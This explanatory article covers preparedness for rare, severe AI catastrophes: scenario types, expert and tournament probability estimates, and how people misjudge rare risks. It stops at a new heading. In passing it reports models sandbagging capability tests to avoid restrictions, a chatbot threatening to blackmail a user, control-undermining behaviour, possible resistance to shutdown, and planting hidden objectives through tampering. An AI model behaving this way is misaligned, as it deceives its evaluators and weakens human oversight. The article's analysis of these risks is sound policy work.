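# Public deliberation and preparedness for low-probability, high-impact AI catastrophes

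## What planning for an AI catastrophe involves

Planning for an AI catastrophe means deciding in advance what a society will do about severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, while experts still disagree about how likely that harm is. It borrows from emergency planning for floods, pandemics, terrorism and nuclear accidents. Governments and the companies that build AI systems each do some of the planning, and researchers supply many of the arguments about it.

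An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI plays a central part and which causes death, injury or loss on the scale of a major national disaster or worse. An event can qualify because of the loss it causes, even if it kills relatively few people. In *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008), the American judge Richard Posner gives the example of the 2005 flooding of New Orleans, which was an enormous loss even though it killed about one person for every 250 who died in the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. Some writers reserve the word for events that could end civilisation. A government planner has reason to use a lower threshold, because a disaster on a national scale already overwhelms the ordinary emergency services.

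People disagree about whether such planning is worthwhile. Some researchers think that AI systems will never acquire the abilities that the worst scenarios require, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. On either view, emergency planning takes effort away from existing problems. Others expect a catastrophe that would leave nobody to carry out a plan, and want to stop the systems before anyone builds them. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026, the non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system that could outdo humans at every cognitive task.

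### The basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. This definition works well when someone can estimate the probability. Before the New Orleans flood, the US Army Corps of Engineers had put the chance of such an event at 0.33% a year, or about one in 300. Over thirty years, the chance is a little over 9% (1 − (1 − 0.0033)^30). An official can weigh that figure against the cost of a higher levee.

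Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on how actions lead to outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Around 2000, for example, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might start a chain reaction that would consume the Earth. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) recounts how two teams tried to set an upper limit on the probability. The European team's limit was 1 in 500 million a year and the Brookhaven team's was 1 in 500,000. Alternative assumptions gave figures from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, a ten-million-fold range. AI presents a similar problem because experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them.

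The remaining terms describe what a society can do, and a town on a river illustrates each of them. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin. The town can build embankments and ban building on low ground, which are both examples in *Prevention*, a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. Emergency response is detecting, containing and managing a crisis once it has begun. The town needs river gauges, sirens, crews to close a breach and buses to take people out. Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and recover, whatever its cause. A hospital with its generator on an upper floor can use it after a flood, a fire or a cyberattack. Preparedness covers everything arranged in advance so that response and recovery will work, such as a stock of boats, evacuation routes, a yearly drill and a written rule on who may order people to leave.

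Authors define these terms differently, which matters to anyone comparing budgets or proposals. Bengio and colleagues count some measures that stop an attack from starting, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, as resilience, although these are prevention in the stricter sense. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses "preparedness" more broadly, to include predicting and preventing emergencies as well as getting ready for them.

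### Four kinds of scenario

Planners work from scenarios, or descriptions of how the harm might happen, because nobody can rehearse for an unspecified disaster. Wasil and colleagues ask only that a scenario be plausible, and they warn that reality will never match one exactly. Four kinds of scenario recur.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require systems that are able to undermine control, are inclined to do so, and have been deployed where they can cause harm. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, that control-undermining behaviour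 had become a major obstacle to safety testing, and they treated it as an early warning. In a scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote for American officials, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. The company gives the model much of its research for fear that a rival will do the same, and evaluators cannot tell whether the model's good behaviour is genuine. Loss of control could also happen more slowly and passively, as people stop overseeing systems whose decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow.

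In an AI-aided biological attack, someone uses an AI system to help make a pathogen or toxin, then releases it to cause disease or death. General-purpose models can explain procedures and troubleshoot failed experiments, which might enable more people to attempt such an attack. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Bengio and colleagues also report sceptics' argument that novices would still struggle to obtain equipment and regulated materials and to carry out difficult laboratory work. This disagreement is hard to settle because a realistic experiment might break the law or an arms treaty, and researchers mostly test harmless substitutes.

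A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, for instance to steal or destroy information. It becomes a catastrophe when it disrupts services such as electricity, water or hospitals for long enough. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Progress since then has been abrupt, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put the rise in vulnerabilities found in some critical software at over 1,000%. Defenders can use the same ability to repair the flaws if they get to them before attackers do. In the cyber scenario described by Wasil and colleagues, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and can then run the model without the developer's safeguards.

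An AI-enabled seizure of power is the least settled of the four. In this scenario, one person or a small group uses AI systems to take control of a state or to escape the checks on power they already hold. Wasil and colleagues do not include it among their three scenarios. Bengio and colleagues give it no separate chapter, but they describe a possible route called tampering, in which someone interferes with a model during development so that it covertly serves their ends after release. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but it is unclear whether anyone could do this to a leading model unnoticed. Some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

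### Why rare, severe risks are hard to plan for

Levee engineers can learn about rare large floods from the record of frequent small ones. Asteroids also leave a usable record. Parson notes that ten-metre objects explode in the upper atmosphere more than once a year, that objects of about fifty metres arrive every few centuries, and that craters on the Earth and the Moon reveal the rest. From this evidence, he says, scientists can estimate an average of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all from the rarest impacts. AI has a growing record of lesser incidents, but nobody knows how to extrapolate from them. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot threatened to blackmail and expose a user, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

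Mistakes may also be impossible to undo. Governments usually improve safety rules after a failure, but they can do so only if society is still in good enough shape to learn from it. Some decisions are permanent even when nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed.

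It is also hard to tell whether prevention has worked, because a catastrophe that was prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen. A levee that holds back a flood at least has a water mark on it. When an AI safeguard blocks a would-be poisoner, the blocked request is one of a great many, most of them from students.

Pandemics and nuclear accidents share these difficulties to different degrees. Severe pandemics are rare, but there have been enough to study, and smaller outbreaks provide further evidence. There have been few serious reactor accidents, though engineers have examined each one closely. A circulating pathogen is as hard to recall as published model weights, and contaminated land can stay unusable for decades. In both fields, ten years without a disaster is weak evidence that the risk is low. AI planners can therefore borrow a good deal from both. Proposals from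 Wasil and colleagues include inspectors who work inside AI companies, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and a preparedness unit with a role like that of the White House office for pandemics.

Planners can borrow only some methods from nuclear emergency planning, because AI changes much faster than reactors do. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents could complete on their own doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A plan that assumes a particular level of ability may therefore be out of date before officials finish circulating it.

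Another difference is that private companies build and run the leading AI systems, and they have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. Companies also run many nuclear plants, but under licence and inspection, whereas most risk management in AI is still voluntary. The likely result is that a developer's staff would see the first signs of trouble, but a government would hold the powers to deal with it. In the loss-of-control scenario described by Wasil and colleagues, some employees are worried but do not know whom to call. Developers also lack the classified intelligence on attackers that governments have.

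The third difference affects testing. A reactor does not respond to the safety plan, and a virus evolves without foresight, but two of the four AI scenarios begin with human attackers, who look for whatever the plan does not cover. A seizure of power might begin with people who helped to write the plan. Counter-terrorism planners are used to such adversaries, but they have not had to deal with equipment that may behave differently when inspected. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when they had information that high scores would lead to restrictions. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a reassuring test result is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a pressure valve.

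### Who plans at present

In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models and develops methods of keeping them under control, and the Central AI Risk Function, which the science ministry set up in autumn 2023, coordinates work on the likelihood and impact of AI risks. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, said in October 2025 that the agency was also considering the risks from autonomous systems that might evade human control. According to the House of Lords Library briefing that describes this work, Britain had no AI-specific legislation. In the United States, Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI-related risk.

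Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 that state what safeguards they will apply when their models reach given levels of capability. These frameworks focus mainly on prevention. A few jurisdictions have begun to require such practices by law, and several large developers have signed a European Union code that commits them to report serious incidents.

International bodies have so far produced more assessments than plans. Over 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers to the report by Bengio and colleagues, which makes no policy recommendations, and the Singapore Consensus covers only research priorities. A United Nations scientific panel issued a preliminary assessment in July 2026. That month, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published the second version of a risk management framework. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*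 (2026) cites both the assessment and the framework.

The public has a small part in this planning. Citizens can vote, join campaigns and answer government consultations when they are held. A British minister promised a consultation on AI legislation in March 2025, but the government had published no bill by the end of that year. Otherwise, the plans treat citizens mainly as people to educate, for example through media literacy programmes. This leaves a gap, because how much risk to accept is a question of values that technical expertise alone cannot answer. Bengio and colleagues define risk tolerance as the level of risk that "an individual or organisation" will take on, which does not address how a whole population should decide what level to accept.

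### From Posner's *Catastrophe* to AI emergency plans

The field owes much of its framing to Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004). Its four chapters cover what the catastrophic risks are, why so little is being done about them, how to evaluate them and how to reduce them. Posner focused on four risks: asteroid impacts, a collider accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He argued that all of them deserved more effort than they were getting, and that a simple comparison of costs and benefits could show this even where the probabilities were little better than guesses. The Complete Review counted a centre for assessing and responding to catastrophic risk among his many suggestions. Parson found the case for paying attention persuasive but the general method thin and unevenly applied. Posner mentioned superintelligent machines but set them aside because he thought they needed decades of further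 science.

Posner's 2008 essay appeared in a collection that treated advanced AI as a global risk, but emergency planning for AI came much later. Governments discussed the subject together at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues published a study of whether the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. A year later the research organisation RAND, commissioned by the British government, published recommendations on detecting, escalating and containing loss-of-control incidents. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus covered risk assessment, safe development and control. The July 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth pillar because Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues concluded from the growing number of incidents that efforts to prevent harm were not enough on their own.

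Planning for an AI catastrophe follows a rough order. Planners first estimate how likely a catastrophe is, correcting for the errors people make when they judge rare events. They then decide how much weight to give a small or disputed probability against costs that are certain and immediate. Next, the public has to say which risks it considers tolerable, meaning risks that a society accepts in return for a benefit, provided those responsible keep them as low as practicable. Surveys give part of the answer, and a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to mirror the population, can give a more considered one. Officials can then divide money and staff between prevention, emergency response and resilience, choose the scenarios to prepare for, and work out which powers and other capabilities the government would need in them, such as the power to order a data centre to cut off a customer.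 They need all of this before they can write an emergency plan. Tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their decisions in an imagined crisis, will show where the plan fails, and planners then return to earlier steps.

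## Estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is

No AI catastrophe has happened, so every published estimate of its probability rests on judgement. Researchers produce these estimates by surveying experts, running forecasting tournaments, questioning a panel anonymously over several rounds, or splitting the event into steps and multiplying their probabilities. The estimates range from one in a million to more than one in five, partly because they cover different events and periods.

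### Expert surveys

The quickest way to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is is to run a survey. Researchers have run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method. Each round asks a large group similar questions, so the results show how opinion changes. But someone can be very good at building AI systems and bad at forecasting, most respondents lose nothing by being wrong, and people with strong views may be more likely to respond.

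One forecast in the December 2024 survey was far too late. The median estimate among more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences was that AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and Benjamin Todd (2026) contrasts this with the survey estimate in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

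Question wording can also mislead the people who report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which polls the same experts repeatedly over three years. One early question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the progress itself, then revised *Introducing LEAP* after a reader explained the error.

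Even a well-worded survey leaves out respondents' uncertainty if it publishes only their best guesses. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The tournament of 2022

Tournaments are meant to fix the lack of incentive. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range political and economic questions, and 80 experts on various threats, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good reasons.

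The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the other participants will say and score well if they get that right. The five AI experts who did best at this put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for the AI experts as a whole. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says this result would favour the lower figures if skill at predicting other people carried over to predicting the distant future. Nobody has shown that it does. Superforecasters are also a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, which would help them guess one another's answers.

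The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (roughly 800 million people) within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, about a sixth of the experts' median. For extinction, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because their forecasts could not be proved wrong for decades. They also report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This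 is a reason to be wary of the highest estimates, but it does not establish the low ones, because the superforecasters have no better record so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

A smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

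Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments suit extreme risks badly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. A better test of the forecasts will come in 2030, when more of the questions resolve. For example, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, such results will help show how accuracy over two or three years relates to accuracy over eight.

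### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Because answers are anonymous, nobody has to defer to a famous colleague, and answering again clears up disagreements that came from misreading the question. However, experts may drift towards the middle of the group without having learned anything.

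*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights.

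The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

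These numbers are probably too high. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and the published figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up. The response format may matter even more. A respondent who had no idea and spread the points evenly across the five levels would give catastrophe a 20% chance. The experts gave different answers for different risks, so they were not just guessing, but the format makes it hard to express a chance of one in a thousand. The study is more useful for ranking the risks than for estimating their probabilities.

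Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the separate risks into one overall probability, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they never asked about the combined risk. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18), but this calculation doesn't hold for correlated risks.

### Breaking the event into steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that plan strategically and seek power in ways nobody intended. He broke the estimate into steps, the first four of which Hadshar lists. He gave a 65% chance that such systems become possible and affordable to build, and an 80% chance that people then have strong incentives to build and deploy them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look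 attractive, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems seek power with severe effects, such as more than $1 trillion in damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying them gives 13.5%. His overall estimate was 5%, which implies a combined probability of a little under 40% for the remaining steps.

A model like this helps readers find the step they dispute and officials see which step a given policy would affect. But modest errors compound. Raising each of the four figures by ten percentage points increases the result to 25%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 6%. People who divide an event into many steps also tend to get a low estimate, because they are reluctant to assign any single step a probability near 100%. The model also covers only one route to catastrophe, so an estimate of the total risk must also include others, such as deliberate misuse.

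Forecasters can also estimate how specific developments would change the risk from a single route to catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 generalist forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants also estimated how that chance would change if AI models passed particular tests or if particular safeguards were in place. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially if models passed the tests. These conditional estimates are more useful to planners than a single figure for the century because they identify a warning sign to watch for and a measure to consider.

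### The estimates in 2026

The most recent large exercise also collected conditional estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026, which used the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity. Panellists considered one world in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares the experts' medians with those from 2022.

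| Forecasters | Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Hadshar) | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 (Hadshar) | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
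| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Hadshar) | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (Hadshar) | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts of 2026 are a different group from those of 2022, so the table does not show that anyone changed their mind. The experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

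### The record of AI forecasts

Most forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but models had reached 94% by September.

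Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points. A more general problem is overconfidence. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) reports asking people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right.

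Superforecasters can be wrong about the pace of AI progress and still be right about the risk of catastrophe, because that risk also depends on whether AI systems pursue harmful goals, whether people give them control of anything important, and how well societies defend themselves. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far, so AI's capabilities can surprise forecasters without its effects on the world surprising them as much.

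A survey after the 2022 tournament helps show how much the pace of AI progress matters. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. When both groups assumed the same progress, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters'.

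The LEAP medians show roughly how far Todd's finding should move an estimate. An official who thought the slow world three times as likely as the rapid one would put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% (0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%). If the progress of 2026 persuaded the official to reverse those weights, the estimate would rise to 8%. That doubling matters, but it is much smaller than the gap between the sceptical and concerned groups in the follow-up to the tournament.

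### The case for a low figure and the case for a high one

The most detailed argument for low estimates concerns extinction. In 2025, a RAND team examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the lead author's article in Scientific American, argues that extinction would be very hard to bring about because people are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. A pathogen that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 800,000 alive. The team could not rule extinction out, but thought it would take sustained effort by a very capable system.

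Tournament participants with low estimates similarly argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. They also expected people to defend themselves, regulators to act, and operators to keep AI away from critical systems. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

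These arguments are strong when applied to extinction but much weaker when applied to lesser catastrophes. A cyberattack could shut down a country's hospitals and power stations for a month without reaching remote villages. The argument from smaller disasters even depends on some of them happening.

People with high estimates reply that catastrophe could happen in many ways and that only one of them has to occur. In the tournament, they argued that safety research was advancing more slowly than AI itself, that AI systems might act to prevent their own shutdown, and that operators would hand over critical systems for efficiency. Several people inside the leading companies now give high figures in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk (Center for AI Safety newsletter,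 September 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). The researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

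One reason to take company researchers seriously is that they can see systems outsiders cannot. But those who speak publicly are not a random sample of their colleagues, and when they give a figure in an interview or a post, they seldom include the definitions and reasoning that a forecasting tournament requires. Christiano's and Nanda's estimates are also for different events, loss of control and extinction respectively.

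Evidence suggests that current models pose a low risk of catastrophe. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It relied much less on safeguards or alignment training, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR gave no probability for later years, but if the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, this conclusion becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

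### Whether "low-probability" is the right label

The label "low-probability" fits the largest AI catastrophes over short periods. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. The label fits less well over a century. The same forecasters, who were the less worried group in the survey, thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about half as likely as a nuclear one and about 40 times as likely as one from natural causes other than disease.

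For events on the scale of a national disaster, the label "low-probability" looks wrong. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031, which puts the experts' probability for that date at around 16%. Fifty deaths is well below the scale of a national disaster, though $100 billion in damage is not. The survey would be more useful to emergency planners if it separated the two.

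That 16% is another reason to doubt the Delphi percentages, because Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a higher probability, over a similar period, to a single category of risk with a threshold of a million deaths. The Delphi definition also covered damage to rights and democracy, which may explain part of the difference.

It is more accurate to call the probability of a global AI catastrophe disputed than low. Informed people's estimates for this century range from a small fraction of 1% to about 20%, and no available evidence can settle the disagreement.

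### From a century to a year

Emergency planners usually work with annual risks, so they need to convert these figures. If the risk is the same every year, the annual probability is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), where P is the total probability and n is the number of years. Over the 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100, a 2% total risk is about 1 in 3,700 a year, and a 12% total risk is about 1 in 580.

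Now suppose all the risk falls within the next ten years, perhaps because by then people will have either learned to control advanced AI or failed to. The 2% becomes about 1 in 500 a year and the 12% about 1 in 79. The total risk is the same, but the annual risk for the coming decade is more than seven times as high.

| Total risk by 2100 | Annual risk if spread evenly | Chance in the next ten years if spread evenly | Annual risk if all within ten years |
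|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 3,700 | 0.27% | 1 in 500 |
| 12% | 1 in 580 | 1.7% | 1 in 79 |

The timing of the risk affects which preparations are worthwhile. A protective measure that takes fifteen years to build would be ready for about four-fifths of a risk spread evenly over time, but too late for a risk that falls entirely within the next ten years. Training staff and agreeing emergency powers can take only months, so they are worth more if the danger is close.

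The published medians suggest something between the two patterns. The 2022 experts' figures imply an annual risk of roughly 1 in 2,300 up to 2030, 1 in 420 from 2031 to 2050, and 1 in 650 for the rest of the century. The 2026 figures for rapid progress imply an annual risk of about 1 in 450 before 2031, which roughly halves after 2050. These are approximations, because the median forecaster for one date may not be the median forecaster for another.

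### Reporting an estimate honestly

A minister who hears that "experts put the risk at 10%" cannot tell whether 10% refers to extinction this century or to a $100 billion loss within five years. An honest estimate includes the event, the threshold, the period, who made the judgement and when, any assumptions about the pace of progress or the precautions taken, and whether the figure is a mean or a median. The range should cover the forecasters' own uncertainty as well as the gap between groups, and Carlini's results suggest making it wider than feels natural. Averaging the sceptics and the worried into a single number would hide their disagreement, which is the most important fact about the estimates.

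For a global catastrophe, a briefing might read: "In mid-2026, one panel of AI experts estimated the chance that, before 2100, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In 2022, without assuming a particular speed of progress, superforecasters put the chance at about 2% and AI experts at 12%. Some informed people give figures well outside this range. They disagree about how fast AI will advance, whether it will pursue harmful goals, and whether societies will react in time."

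## How people misjudge rare risks, and how to inform them

An estimate of a rare risk is useful only if people can understand it. Psychologists have found that people regularly misjudge small probabilities and very large harms in several ways. Some of these errors lead people to overestimate a risk and others to underestimate it, so nobody can tell from psychology alone whether a population will worry too much or too little about an AI catastrophe.

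### Frightening outcomes and vivid examples

When an outcome is frightening enough, people think about how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this error in *Probability Neglect* (2002). His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, published in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Some participants imagined a chance of losing $20, and others imagined a chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock. Both groups said how much they would pay to avoid the risk. The median payment to avoid the $20 loss rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at 99%. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10.

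Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker support. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a small cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment by 173% when he described the cancer plainly and by 81% when he described it in gruesome detail, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both cases the payment rose far less than tenfold, which suggests that people handle small probabilities poorly even when they are calm.

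People also tend to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe". In a study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying was one in four million per trip. Over 55 years of two trips a day, the chance of dying would be about 1 in 100. It can be sensible for one person to ignore a tiny risk on one day, but a government can be wrong to ignore it because the risk applies to many people. If each of 200 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, about 400 of them will die.

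Neglecting probability can therefore make people overreact or underreact. Someone who pictures an AI takeover vividly may react to a chance of 1 in 10,000 much as they would to 1 in 100, while someone who finds the idea silly may treat both as zero. Fear also affects what people want done. According to Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), frightened people often exaggerate how much a protective measure will help.

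A related error is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read people lists of names in which one sex had slightly fewer names but more famous ones. Of the 99 people who compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. Sunstein reports that the same habit affects insurance. People on flood plains are much less likely to buy flood insurance when there has been no recent flood, and demand for earthquake insurance rises after an earthquake and then declines as memories fade. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so the examples that come to mind are mostly from films.

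### Large numbers of victims

Concern fails to keep pace with the number of people in danger. In a 1997 experiment, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People were judging the share of victims saved, so they required the same money to save about eleven times as many lives when the disease threatened more people.

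Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tested a possible remedy on 1,000 Americans. They asked how likely human extinction this century would have to be before people would make preventing it society's highest priority. One group first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million, which lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But this group gave extinction no more priority than the others did when weighing it against healthcare, education and other current problems, so people can apparently accept a point about scale without changing what they want the government to do.

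Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which step was worse, the one from no deaths to 80% or the one from 80% to 100%. Many philosophers who study extinction choose the second step because it also removes every future generation, but only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans chose it.

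The answers changed when the researchers added information. When they reminded people that survivors could recover and humanity could go on to a long future, 50% of the British group and 39% of the American group chose the second step. When they described that future as far better than the present, the figures were 77% and 67%.

The original answers are defensible, because four-fifths of the deaths occur in the first step and a person may reasonably care most about people who are alive now. But the effect of the reminder suggests that many participants had not thought about the long term at all. To the public, "extinction" will often sound little worse than "a disaster that kills most people", even if specialists expect the word to carry special weight.

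### Whether worry runs out

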